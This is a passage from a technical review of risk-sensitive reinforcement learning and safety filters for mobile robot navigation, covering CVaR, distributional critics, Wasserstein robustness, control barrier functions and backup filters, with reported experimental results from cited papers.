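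CVaR can also serve as a limit. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) maximizes average return subject to a cap on the CVaR of the safety cost. This addresses the earlier problem, in which a budget of 10 on the average cost allows a cost of 100 on one run in ten, because the CVaR over the worst tenth is 100. But if the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the CVaR is p/β, and the cap is only a stricter limit on the average collision rate. The paper's cost also starts before contact, at a danger distance, so it can vary from run to run, and the tail then adds information beyond the average.

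CVaR is also linked to probabilistic guarantees. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) explains that CVaR is never higher than the return at the edge of the tail. If the CVaR at β = 0.05 is above zero, then at most 5% of runs can return zero or less. But this bound holds for the true distribution of returns, and a planner has only a network's estimate of the distribution in a simulator.

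### How a network learns the bad outcomes

In many reinforcement learning methods, a network called the *critic* estimates the average return after an action. An average isn't enough to compute CVaR, because route A and a route that always returns 11.34 have the same average but different CVaRs. *Distributional reinforcement learning* trains the critic to estimate the whole distribution of returns, usually through its quantiles. The quantile at fraction τ is the value that a fraction τ of returns do not exceed. For route A, the quantile at τ = 0.02 is −10, and the quantile at τ = 0.5 is 12.

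Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, describe a common version, the implicit quantile network. It takes an observation, a possible action and a fraction τ, and it outputs an estimate of that quantile. Training and use go as follows:

1. The robot acts in the simulator, and the software stores the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation.
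2. The software draws several fractions τ at random and computes the critic's estimates for the action taken. It also computes a set of targets, each of which is the reward plus γ times an estimated quantile at the next step.
3. It compares every estimate with every target and adjusts the critic. The errors count unequally. For τ = 0.1, an estimate that is one point too high counts nine times as much as one that is a point too low, so the estimate settles where about a tenth of the targets lie below it.
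4. To choose an action, the software averages the estimates for fractions between 0 and β, which approximates CVaR, and takes the action with the highest average.

The last step only works with a short list of actions to compare. A robot that can drive at any speed has too many possible commands to list, so a second network, the *actor*, learns to output commands for which the average of the lower quantiles is high.

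Quantile estimates are learned from training runs, so if a rare event never happens in those runs, the lowest quantiles won't reflect it.

### An early test on a wheeled robot

In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) trained such a planner for an indoor robot with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second. The policy received distances to obstacles within 3 metres, the positions of the next two waypoints and the robot's speeds. In one setting the robot's sensors covered only about 86 degrees ahead, and in the other it had 18 distance readings spread all around it. The reward was 10 points for reaching the goal, −10 for a collision and −0.02 per step, plus points for driving fast and straight towards the next waypoint.

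The networks took β as an extra input, and the software drew a new β for each training episode. An operator could then change the robot's caution later without retraining it. Choi and colleagues tested each planner in 500 episodes, spread over 50 simulated environments that it had not met in training. An episode always lasted 1,000 steps, so a robot could collide several times. These are the average numbers of collisions per episode, with standard deviations:

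| Planner | Narrow view | Sparse view |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional, β = 0.25 | 0.67 ± 2.06 | 0.19 ± 0.48 |
| Distributional, β = 0.5 | 0.59 ± 1.03 | 0.29 ± 0.62 |
| Distributional, β = 0.75 | 0.81 ± 1.75 | 0.42 ± 0.93 |
| Distributional, β = 1 (risk-neutral) | 1.15 ± 2.48 | 0.55 ± 1.03 |
| Ordinary critic, adjustable penalty set to 10 | 1.60 ± 2.55 | 1.23 ± 1.59 |
| Ordinary critic, adjustable penalty set to 20 | 1.58 ± 2.68 | 0.81 ± 1.08 |
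| Ordinary critic, fixed penalty of 10 | 1.76 ± 2.02 | 1.62 ± 2.48 |

Lower β mostly meant fewer collisions, but much of the improvement over the ordinary critic came at β = 1, where actions are chosen without risk aversion. In the sparse setting, collisions fell from 1.62 with the ordinary critic to 0.55 at β = 1 and 0.19 at β = 0.25. The result at β = 1 may have benefited from sharing a network with lower values of β, and it was worse in a second version of the training procedure, with 1.00 collisions.

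Choi and colleagues conclude that risk-aware methods can work better than raising the collision penalty. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they only doubled the penalty. By the formula for route A, doubling the loss from a crash corresponds roughly to β = 0.5, and at that level the distributional planner collided far less. However, it also collided less at β = 1 with the original penalty. The comparison still needs a distributional planner with a heavier penalty, which they did not test.

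The standard deviations are larger than the averages, so many episodes had no collision and a few had a lot. With 500 episodes, the difference between 0.67 and 0.59 could easily be chance, but the difference between 0.67 and 1.15 is harder to dismiss. Luck in training is a bigger worry, because the results come from one trained planner per method and setting. When Choi and colleagues trained a separate planner for each β, the one with β = 0.25 collided more often than the one with β = 0.75 in both settings (1.05 against 0.72, and 0.76 against 0.63).

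These collision rates are also high. An episode lasted about 140 seconds, so 0.19 collisions per episode is one every 12 minutes of driving.

The team then ran the planners on a real robot in an office, once in each direction along a 53.7-metre course. The ordinary planner collided three times on the way out and twice on the way back. The planner with adjustable β had no collisions at β = 0.25 and one at β = 0.75. Two planners, each trained for a single β, also had no collisions. The one trained for β = 0.25 took 141 and 128 seconds, and the one trained for β = 0.75 took 104 and 114. The more cautious planner thus took 23% longer overall, with no visible benefit, though two runs per planner can't show much about safety.

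### Caution that makes things worse

A fixed β is limiting because the caution that suits a crowded room may leave a robot stuck in a narrow corridor. In *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, McConnell and Englot (2023) therefore let a simulated boat adjust its risk sensitivity automatically. According to Zhang and colleagues, the planner is trained risk-neutrally and lowers β when an obstacle is near.

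Zhang and colleagues tested this and several alternatives on a simulated boat that cannot sense the currents around it. The easy setting had 4 whirlpools and 6 obstacles, and the hard one had 8 and 10. Each success rate comes from 150 layouts:

| Training | Action choice in the test | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | CVaR, β = 0.25 | 30.7% | 17.3% |
| Risk-neutral | CVaR, β = 0.5 | 54.7% | 43.3% |
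| Risk-neutral | CVaR, β = 0.75 | 92.0% | 67.3% |
| Risk-neutral | Risk-neutral | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Risk-neutral | β adjusted by distance | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Varied weights | CVaR, β = 0.25 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Varied weights | Risk-neutral | 96.0% | 82.7% |
| Varied weights | Mild worst case | 97.3% | 86.7% |

The most cautious setting, β = 0.25, was by far the most dangerous. In the easy test, only 1.3% of the risk-neutrally trained boat's runs at this setting timed out, so nearly all its failures were collisions or departures from the test area. When it arrived, it took 83 seconds on average, compared with 35 at the risk-neutral setting.

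Zhang and colleagues blame CVaR, which discards the upper three-quarters of the distribution. A mismatch with training probably also contributed. The critic was trained to estimate the outcome of taking one action and then driving risk-neutrally, so its estimates don't describe a boat that makes a cautious choice at every step. Choi's planner was trained at every level of β, which may be why β = 0.25 worked much better there.

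The method in the last three rows randomly varies the weights on the quantiles during training, so the boat tries actions that suit different attitudes to risk. This variation fades during training, and in theory the critic ends close to the ordinary risk-neutral solution. In the test, the software scores each action by its worst weighted average, using only weights within a small distance ρ of equal weighting.

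That restriction is very tight. For small ρ, the worst case is approximately the average return minus √(2ρ) standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues chose ρ = 0.005 on separate validation layouts, which subtracts about 0.1 standard deviations. By comparison, CVaR at β = 0.25 subtracts 1.27 standard deviations for a normal distribution. For a simulated indoor drone, they chose ρ = 0.0001, which subtracts about 0.014 standard deviations, and the success rate was 84.3%, compared with 84.0% for the risk-neutral choice. More varied training helped much more than choosing actions cautiously. All of these results are from simulation, and the differences of three or four points between the best settings are within the spread of the results.

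Risk-averse training can also define the worst case by type of sensor noise. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, group a boat's training data by noise type and train the critic to do well on the group where its errors are largest. They report a 13.5% higher success rate in simulation than the next-best method. This worst case includes only the noise types in the training data, and it is based on the critic's prediction errors, which affect collisions only indirectly.

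Safety filters can also use CVaR, although *DiffCVaR* (2026) notes that a fixed risk level can make them too conservative in dense, fast-moving scenes.

### Why the worst tail doesn't split into steps

The average return of a run equals the average next reward plus the average return from the next state onwards. A planner that picks the action with the best average at every step therefore maximizes the average over the whole run. CVaR does not add up this way, so the usual method of picking the action with the best CVaR at every step may not maximize CVaR over the whole run.

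*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) gives a counterexample, illustrated here with specific numbers. A robot drives down an aisle. In 80% of runs, the aisle is clear and the robot earns 1 point. In the other 20%, the aisle is blocked, and the robot can either give up and earn 0.05 points or try a side passage. The side passage is clear 80% of the time, in which case the robot earns 1 point. Otherwise it earns nothing. Let β be 0.1.

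At the blockage, the side passage fails 20% of the time, so the worst tenth of outcomes are all failures and score 0. Giving up scores 0.05, so a robot that maximizes CVaR at that point gives up. Over whole runs, however, a robot that always tries the side passage fails only 4% of the time. The worst 10% of its runs are that 4% plus 6% that succeed, so its CVaR is 0.6. If it gives up at every blockage, a fifth of its runs earn 0.05, and its CVaR is 0.05. Maximizing CVaR at each step therefore cuts the CVaR of the whole run to a twelfth of what was possible.

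The plan that was best at the start is no longer best at the blockage, even though it already covered that situation. This is called *time inconsistency*. There are two ways to define the objective. *Static CVaR*, which is what most people have in mind, is the CVaR of the return over the whole run. *Dynamic CVaR* applies CVaR at every step to the CVaR of everything that follows. It is consistent over time but hard to interpret. At β = 0.25, each step can multiply the probability of a bad event by up to 4, so over ten steps, or one second of driving, a chain of bad events can be weighted as if it were a million times more likely than it is. Lim and Malik show that dynamic CVaR can also be too optimistic.

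They prove that choosing step by step can fail to find the best policy under either static or dynamic CVaR. In the aisle example, this rule misses the static optimum. In another example, the robot must decide at the start whether to take a similar two-stage gamble or a small certain reward. Under the rule, it takes the gamble, although the certain reward is better under dynamic CVaR. Choi's actor and Zhang's boat both use versions of this rule. Setting β = 0.25 in such a planner therefore doesn't guarantee the best possible performance in the worst quarter of its runs.

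Lim and Malik address this by tracking the reward so far. The robot compares each action's possible returns with a threshold that shifts with that reward, so it may act differently at the same spot after a good start than after a bad one. They show that in some tasks the right solution is stable under their training rule, but they don't show that training always finds it.

An alternative is to track the current risk level, which changes during a run. Many papers relied on this approach before *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can fail. In the paper's counterexample, a run starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, a safe action returns 0, and a risky one returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The second state always returns 10.

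With β = 0.5, the safe action gives a CVaR of 0, because the worst half of runs all return 0. The risky action gives (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the method gives 4. It overestimates because it lets the choice of action depend on how heavily the worst case weights each state, whereas a real policy must choose before those weights are set. Finer calculation doesn't correct this error, which is dangerous because it makes the policy look safer than any policy can be.

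In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) also prove that in some tasks, no single policy that tracks risk this way can be optimal for every starting risk level. This is because two runs that started at different risk levels can reach the same state with the same current risk level and still need different actions. They recommend training separate policies for specific risk levels. Their proof doesn't directly rule out Choi's network, which holds β fixed during a run and can in principle represent a different policy for each value of β.

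Hau and colleagues found that the same calculation is correct for evaluating a policy that is already fixed. Engineers can also skip the calculation, run the finished planner many times and average its worst returns. With 500 runs and β = 0.05, that is the average of the worst 25. Choi and Zhang don't report this average; both report average rewards, along with collisions or success rates.

### What CVaR covers when the simulator is wrong

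CVaR has a second definition that explains why people associate it with robustness. Suppose outcome i has probability pᵢ and return xᵢ. Then

CVaR = the minimum of Σ qᵢxᵢ, over all probabilities qᵢ that sum to 1 and satisfy qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/β

CVaR is the lowest average return over all distributions in which no outcome is more than 1/β times as likely as under the original distribution. The minimum is reached by giving the worst outcome as much probability as this limit allows, then the next worst, until the total reaches 1. Only the worst fraction β of the original outcomes then has any probability, and each of these outcomes is 1/β times as likely as it was, so CVaR is their average return.

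For route A at β = 0.05, the collision probability can rise twentyfold, from 3% to 60%. The good outcome then has a probability of 40%, so the average is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 12 = −1.2, as before.

So if a planner has a CVaR of 5 in the simulator at β = 0.05, its average return will be at least 5 in any world where no outcome is more than 20 times as likely as in the simulator. Choi and colleagues cite this guarantee against a class of modelling errors as a reason to use such measures. The guarantee is narrower than it seems, because an outcome here is a whole run and small errors multiply over the run. If wheel slip is twice as likely on the real floor as in the simulator, a run with five independent slips is up to 32 times as likely, which exceeds the limit of 20.

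A more serious gap is that CVaR doesn't account for events that never occur in training. Godbout and Durand point out that the reweighting multiplies probabilities, so an event with zero probability stays at zero. If the simulator contains no glass doors, a planner trained with CVaR isn't rewarded for avoiding them at any β. CVaR also wouldn't have taught Hao's robot arm to allow for thicker pillars, because every pillar in training had the same radius.

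Other risk measures have the same gap if they only reweight the original outcomes. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, study one that uses relative entropy to limit how far the probabilities can change, the same measure of distance that Zhang and colleagues use for their boat. They added a zero-probability disaster to a small example, and the measured risk did not change when they raised the disaster's loss from 50 to 1,000.

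### Moving probability to unseen outcomes

*Wasserstein-robust training* allows for outcomes that the simulator never produced. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. In the standard set-up, described in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the simulator gives a distribution of next states for each state and action, and the planner maximizes its return under the worst distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of it. In Ganguly and Křetínský's example, the corresponding risk measure rose by 807.5 as the loss from the impossible disaster grew.

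This could also address the lack of clearance in paths learned with contact penalties. Suppose a robot always passes a pillar at 10 centimetres in simulation. Moving 5% of the probability from there to contact takes 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 centimetres of effort, so with ε = 0.5 centimetres the worst case includes collisions in 5% of runs. The collision rate would be 1% at a clearance of 50 centimetres and 100% at 5 millimetres. A wider path is therefore better under the exact worst case, even if no simulated run touches the pillar.

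Unfortunately, the exact worst case is hard to compute when a neural network estimates the returns. A common shortcut uses the bound

worst-case average ≥ ordinary average − ε × L

where L, the *Lipschitz constant*, is the steepest change in the return per unit of distance. Alptürk and Renganathan (2022), in *Path Planning Using Wassertein Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, applied it to a simulated point robot in a square with two round obstacles. They compared ε = 0 with ε = 0.067 over 100,000 test episodes for each of three noise levels. At the middle level, collisions fell from 3.1% to 2.4%, the share of runs that neither collided nor arrived rose from 0.3% to 1.8%, and the share that reached the goal fell from 96.4% to 95.7%.

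The gain and the drawback are both small, and the shortcut may not have produced the gain. The exact worst case favors paths with more clearance. The shortcut loses this advantage because ε and L are the same for every action, so the subtraction acts like an extra penalty per step and gives the robot no direct reason to prefer a wider path.

The same cancellation occurs in an example from Ganguly and Křetínský. An agent can sprint across a bridge, which is worth 100 points if conditions are good and −1,000 if they are bad, or crawl across safely for fewer points. It should sprint once it is 98.3% sure that conditions are good. The robust terms drop out of the comparison, and an ordinary risk-neutral calculation gives the same threshold, so the caution comes entirely from the large penalty for falling.

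Wasserstein methods also leave the designer with difficult choices. A larger ε covers more unexpected outcomes but makes the robot slower or more likely to stop. The distance must reflect which errors are plausible. If the state describes only positions, for example, moving probability between states cannot represent a wet floor. The planner also needs a return for each unseen outcome, and the critic's estimate may be wrong because no training run reached that outcome. Researchers are still working on the training algorithms. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026), for example, derives update rules for policies that choose actions at random. Evidence that such training reduces collisions in real mobile robots is still missing.

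### Chance and ignorance

A spread of possible returns can come from chance in the world (*aleatoric uncertainty*) or from gaps in what the planner has learned (*epistemic uncertainty*). Whether a pedestrian will step out from behind a corner is a matter of chance, at least from the robot's limited viewpoint, and more training won't remove that uncertainty. Returns are also uncertain for a planner that has never driven on a wet floor, but training on wet floors would fix that.

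The quantiles in distributional reinforcement learning describe the randomness of outcomes in the simulator. If 3% of simulated pedestrians step out, a well-trained critic should reflect this in its lowest quantiles. In an unfamiliar place, the same critic still outputs a full set of quantiles, and they may lie close together around a high return, so a narrow spread there is not evidence of safety. A smaller β doesn't help, because it only puts more weight on unreliable estimates. Measuring uncertainty caused by limited training data requires other methods, such as comparing several separately trained networks.

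Ganguly and Křetínský make caution depend directly on uncertainty. In their main example, a drone crosses a canyon without knowing whether the wind is calm or gusty. It keeps a probability for each possibility, updates both as it flies, and sets ε in proportion to its remaining uncertainty. It flies slowly at first, then at full speed once it is about 63% sure that the wind is calm. In a separate five-state example, the return given up for robustness fell from 8.4 with no information to 4.4 at 95% confidence, and to zero once the agent had identified the conditions.

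This is a sensible way to avoid permanent overcaution, but it works only if the true conditions are on the agent's list. If a drone's list includes only calm and gusty air and the drone meets icing, the probability it assigns to calm air may rise to 1. Its ε then shrinks to zero, and it loses its protection against unseen outcomes.

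## Filters that correct unsafe commands near static obstacles

A safety filter checks each command from the policy before the robot carries it out. It passes safe commands to the motors unchanged and alters the others, ideally as little as possible. Penalties and risk-averse training influence which commands the policy tends to output, but don't include this check. Proofs about safety filters are simplest for static obstacles, because a robot that stops in time is safe.

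### Stopping distance

Any such proof depends on how far the robot travels before it stops:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

The delay lasts from when an obstacle comes into range until the brakes take effect, so it includes the sensor's scan, the computation and the motors' response. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a robot needs 0.7 metres to stop from 1 metre per second and 2.4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second.

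The sensor has to detect obstacles at least that far away, and in practice somewhat further. If the LiDAR sits 30 centimetres behind the robot's front edge and the designer wants the robot to stop 20 centimetres short of an obstacle, the sensor needs a range of 2.9 metres at a speed of 2 metres per second. It needs this range even for thin poles and dark surfaces, which are harder to detect than a white wall.

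Solving the formula for speed gives a speed limit for a clear distance D ahead of the robot:

maximum speed = √((braking × delay)² + 2 × braking × D) − braking × delay

With the same delay and braking, the speed limit is 3.0 metres per second with 5 metres clear ahead and 1.2 with 1 metre clear. A long-range sensor doesn't raise the limit at a blind corner, where only the first metre may be visible. If a wet floor halves the braking, the limit with 5 metres clear falls to 2.1 metres per second.

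*SAFER* (Srouji, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula in an emergency brake for a self-balancing indoor robot with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. The software projects the robot forward at its present speed for delay + speed / (2 × braking), which covers exactly the stopping distance. If the projected path touches an obstacle, the robot brakes as hard as it can. If that path is clear but one twice as long touches an obstacle, a learned policy proposes a gentler correction. The training reward penalizes every emergency stop, so the policy could learn in a real office mostly from stops instead of crashes.

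### Control barrier functions

An emergency brake does nothing until the last moment and then stops the robot completely. A *control barrier function* slows the robot gradually. It is a function h that is positive in free space and zero at the edge of an obstacle, and the filter enforces the condition

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The gain α sets how quickly h may fall. In the simplest case, the robot reaches any commanded velocity instantly and h is its clearance. The condition then limits the closing speed to α times the clearance. With α = 0.75 per second, the limit is 0.375 metres per second at a clearance of 0.5 metres, 0.075 metres per second at 0.1 metres, and zero at the wall. Even if the robot always approaches at the limit, its clearance shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt) and never reaches zero.

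To change the policy's command as little as possible, the filter picks the velocity v that solves

minimize ‖v − v_policy‖² subject to ∇h · v ≥ −αh

where ∇h, the gradient of h, points in the direction in which h rises fastest, away from the obstacle. With a single obstacle constraint and no speed limits, the solution is a formula:

v = v_policy + max(0, −αh − ∇h · v_policy) × ∇h / ‖∇h‖²

Suppose the policy commands 0.8 metres per second towards a wall and 0.6 metres per second along it, at a clearance of 0.5 metres. The filter cuts the approach speed to 0.375 metres per second and leaves the speed along the wall unchanged. At a clearance of 2 metres, the limit on approach speed is 1.5 metres per second, so the filter would not change the command.

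With the filter, a robot heading straight for a wall at 1 metre per second begins to slow 1.33 metres away and takes about 3.5 seconds to get from there to 10 centimetres from the wall, compared with 1.2 seconds without the filter.

### The gap left by limited braking

A larger α lets the robot move faster near obstacles, but real robots can't change speed instantly. With α = 2 per second, the barrier condition lets a robot 1 metre from a wall approach it at 2 metres per second. The robot needs 2.4 metres to stop from that speed, so it will hit the wall even though it satisfies the condition at that moment.

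To keep satisfying the condition, a robot approaching an obstacle at the highest speed it allows must decelerate at α times its speed. Here that is 4 metres per second squared, four times what its brakes can achieve. Lowering α to 0.5 reduces the required deceleration at 2 metres per second to 1 metre per second squared, which solves the problem if the delay is negligible. But the robot then needs 4 metres of clear space ahead, twice its actual braking distance, to drive at 2 metres per second.

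A better h includes speed, for example clearance minus stopping distance. It is positive when the robot can still brake in time, so it describes *recoverable states*, from which the robot can still avoid a collision with its available braking and steering. When the filter commands acceleration, h needs a change like this anyway, because acceleration affects clearance only through its second derivative. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that the ordinary condition is therefore insufficient for a barrier based on position alone. One remedy is to apply the barrier condition to a new function, the rate of change of h plus a constant times h.

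However, using higher derivatives doesn't remove the motors' limits. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) makes the general point that h can be positive even when no command within the robot's limits satisfies the condition. The filter therefore also has to check that the robot can still escape.

### Backup manoeuvres, reachability and learned recovery

A *backup filter* keeps an escape manoeuvre in reserve, usually braking to a standstill. It simulates each command for a short time, followed by the manoeuvre, and accepts the command only if the simulated robot touches nothing and ends in a state where it can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still. Otherwise the robot carries out the manoeuvre that passed the check in the previous cycle. A robot that starts with a valid escape therefore always has one, provided the simulation is accurate.

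A filter that can only brake will sometimes intervene too early. A robot that can accelerate sideways at 1 metre per second squared needs 0.77 seconds to shift by 30 centimetres. At 2 metres per second, it travels 1.95 metres in that time plus the 0.2-second delay, so it could still dodge a narrow pillar 2 metres ahead even though it can no longer brake in time.

*Reachability analysis* considers every possible manoeuvre instead of one. For each state x it calculates

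V(x) = max over commands, min over disturbances, of the lowest clearance along the path

V is positive when some sequence of commands avoids a collision even under the worst disturbance the model allows, and zero or negative when that disturbance makes a collision unavoidable. The filter can leave the policy's commands unchanged while V is positive and switch to the nearest safe command when V reaches zero. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) states that, with this filter, a robot that starts with a positive V stays safe throughout the period the calculation covers.

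The computation needed to find V grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the robot, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Agile But Safe*. Lin, Peng and Bansal therefore model a four-legged robot with only a few variables and treat slipping and other modelling errors as a disturbance. They estimate the size of the disturbance from recent motion and train a network to predict V from the LiDAR scan. The filter works with many policies without retraining. But the proof applies to the true V, which the network may predict wrongly, and recent motion on a dry floor is a poor guide to how much the robot will slip on a wet patch ahead.

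*Agile But Safe* was an early demonstration of learned recovery at high speed. It first trained an agile policy that ran a four-legged Unitree Go1 at up to 3.1 metres per second. It then used 200,000 simulated episodes to train a network to predict whether that policy would reach its goal without a collision, given the robot's motion, the goal and 11 distance readings. When the predicted risk is too high, the software searches the velocities that the network rates as safe for the one that brings the robot closest to its goal. A separate recovery policy then carries out that velocity command.

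They tested this in simulation with eight obstacles in an area of 5.5 by 4 metres. Each row averages three trained policies, and the speeds come from successful runs only:

| Planner | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Agile policy with recovery | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Policy trained with a collision budget | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

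Recovery removed almost three-quarters of the collisions, but most of those runs timed out instead of reaching the goal. It also beat constrained training on collisions and speed. The 5.7% collision rate is not a proven bound, because networks make the prediction and carry out the recovery. The rate also depends heavily on the details of training. It rose to 14.7% when He and colleagues labelled only the collision itself as a failure, instead of also marking the ten time steps before it as increasingly dangerous.

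### A barrier filter on a humanoid

*Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (Compton, Olkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest hardware comparison with a filter on and off. A learned planner sends velocity commands through the filter to a separate walking controller on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The filter removes the floor from the LiDAR points, marks the rest on a flat grid of 5-centimetre cells, and widens every obstacle by the robot's radius. It then computes h and makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies the barrier condition with α = 0.75.

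Their h is the solution of Poisson's equation, which also describes the height of a stretched membrane under a load. This h is zero at the edges of obstacles and rises smoothly between them. Because it is not the clearance in metres, the limit of 0.375 metres per second at half a metre doesn't apply. Clearance has a sharp ridge midway between two obstacles, where the direction of the nearest one flips. In *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025) found that a filter based on clearance made a simulated robot oscillate at such ridges, while one based on the smooth function did not.

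Compton and colleagues ran the robot through three sets of obstacles, ten times per set with the filter off and ten with it on. One set had familiar obstacles, which were solid and convex like many in training. Another had unfamiliar ones, ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out. The last had thin tubes hanging at head height, which they chose because little of the LiDAR's light hits them.

| Obstacles | Filter | Runs with a collision | Average time to goal |
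|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Off | 0 of 10 | 5.9 s |
| Familiar | On | 0 of 10 | 6.7 s |
| Ladders with tubes | Off | 2 of 10 | 7.5 s |
| Ladders with tubes | On | 0 of 10 | 11.0 s |
| Hanging tubes | Off | 4 of 10 | 5.5 s |
| Hanging tubes | On | 0 of 10 | 6.9 s |

The robot reached its goal in all 60 runs, including the six with a collision. Ten runs per condition are too few to establish a low collision rate, but the comparison between filter on and filter off is fair because both used the same starting points and goals.

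The filter used the robot's own LiDAR, so the readings must have contained the tubes. The policy apparently failed to respond to shapes that were not in its training. The filter treats any point above the floor as an obstacle, whatever its shape, so it can correct a policy that responds wrongly to good sensor data. With the filter, the robot took 14% longer among familiar obstacles, where there were no collisions to prevent, 47% longer among the ladders and 25% longer among the hanging tubes.

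### SAFTER: a filter that checks for an escape

Compton's filter assumes that the robot follows velocity commands immediately. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) adds a backup manoeuvre. Its robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2, receives velocity commands of up to 2 metres per second, ten times a second. At each update, the filter simulates four seconds in which the commanded speed decays to zero. It checks 120 LiDAR points at 20 moments, giving 2,400 conditions, plus others for the present moment, the final position and the command limits.

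A solver that handles each condition separately took 30.5 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. Cinun and Hu instead combine all the safety margins cᵢ into a single number with a *smooth minimum*:

−(1/κ) × log(Σ e^(−κcᵢ))

This number is never higher than the smallest margin, so if it is positive, every condition holds. The filter applies the barrier condition only to this number, so the correction has a formula like the one for a single wall, and the total time falls to 2.5 milliseconds.

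The policy is also trained with the filter in place. The training algorithm calculates how a change in the policy's command would alter the filter's output. For example, if the filter is blocking movement towards a wall, a command to move faster towards the wall has no effect, and the policy learns from that.

Cinun and Hu's theorem guarantees that the modelled robot stays out of obstacles, respects its speed limits and always has a braking manoeuvre that is safe at the moments checked. It assumes that the model is correct, the filter acts continuously, the robot starts in a certified state and a permitted correction always exists. Cinun and Hu state that the theorem doesn't cover errors in how the robot's body follows commands, hidden surfaces, moving obstacles or arbitrary LiDAR noise.

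They tested the planner in three simulated layouts that it had not met in training, with 500 runs each, and on two real courses with 30 runs each. The figures are success rates:

| Training and filter | Slightly changed layout | Narrower passages | New shapes, tightest gaps | Real course 1 | Real course 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Barrier without backup check | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% | 56.7% | 16.7% |
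| Backup check with a numerical solver | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% | not tested | not tested |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| SAFTER, no penalty for corrections | 95.6% | 94.4% | 76.2% | not tested | not tested |
| SAFTER, training ignores how the filter alters changes | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% | not tested | not tested |

The backup check accounts for most of the improvement over a plain barrier. The fast formula seems to help mainly with speed, since the version with a numerical solver did better in two layouts and worse in one.

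None of SAFTER's simulated runs timed out, so the robot never failed by cautiously standing still. In the tightest layout, 38.6% of runs ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall. The version in the last row uses the same filter as the main version and differs only in training, yet 93.8% of its runs failed. A filter that guaranteed safety on the simulated robot would have prevented collisions under either policy. Some of the failures may be falls, which the theorem doesn't cover, but the robot clearly depended on a policy that had learned to work with the filter.

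Cinun and Hu count collisions, falls and wall contact together, so their results don't show which assumption failed. Their parameters suggest two candidates, braking and delay. In the filter's braking model, speed decays at a rate of 8 per second, so a robot moving at 2 metres per second stops within 25 centimetres. Its initial deceleration would be 16 metres per second squared, well above what a legged robot can achieve on an ordinary floor. At that speed, other conditions in the filter require about 1.8 metres between the robot's front and an obstacle straight ahead. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, that distance is enough only if the real robot brakes at 1.4 metres per second squared or harder.

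The other candidate is the space the filter requires around a stopped robot. Every obstacle must lie outside an ellipse about 2.4 metres long and 2 metres wide, although the robot is only 31 centimetres wide. A robot in a narrower passage is not in a certified state, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### What can break the guarantee

Barrier and backup filters can only avoid obstacles that the robot's sensors detect. LiDAR light passes through glass, so in one trial Compton and colleagues had to cover a glass door and window with cardboard because the robot might otherwise have tried to walk through them. Their filter would not have prevented this, since its map would have shown free space. Srouji and colleagues added ultrasonic sensors to detect glass. Learned perception can also miss solid objects. In a dim corridor, the robot in *Agile But Safe* had its only collision when it hit objects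 that the network estimating distances from camera images had failed to detect.

*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that needs only an ordinary colour camera. In the test, the robot was commanded to drive straight ahead at 0.75 metres per second regardless of obstacles, and the filter steered it away from walls and stopped it for people. The result is encouraging, but a proof about barrier functions doesn't guarantee that the network will recognize each obstacle.

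The guarantee also needs an accurate model of the robot. Bahati and colleagues used the same kind of filter on a four-legged robot and a humanoid, both with moving obstacles. The value of h stayed positive on the four-legged robot but briefly became negative on the humanoid, because the humanoid lagged behind its velocity commands, though it did not collide with anything. *Layered Safety* (2026) states that its guarantee for legged robots holds if they track velocity commands accurately. A heavy load, a weak battery or a slippery floor can all make tracking worse. Engineers can add a margin for the largest error they expect, but the proof then depends on that estimate.

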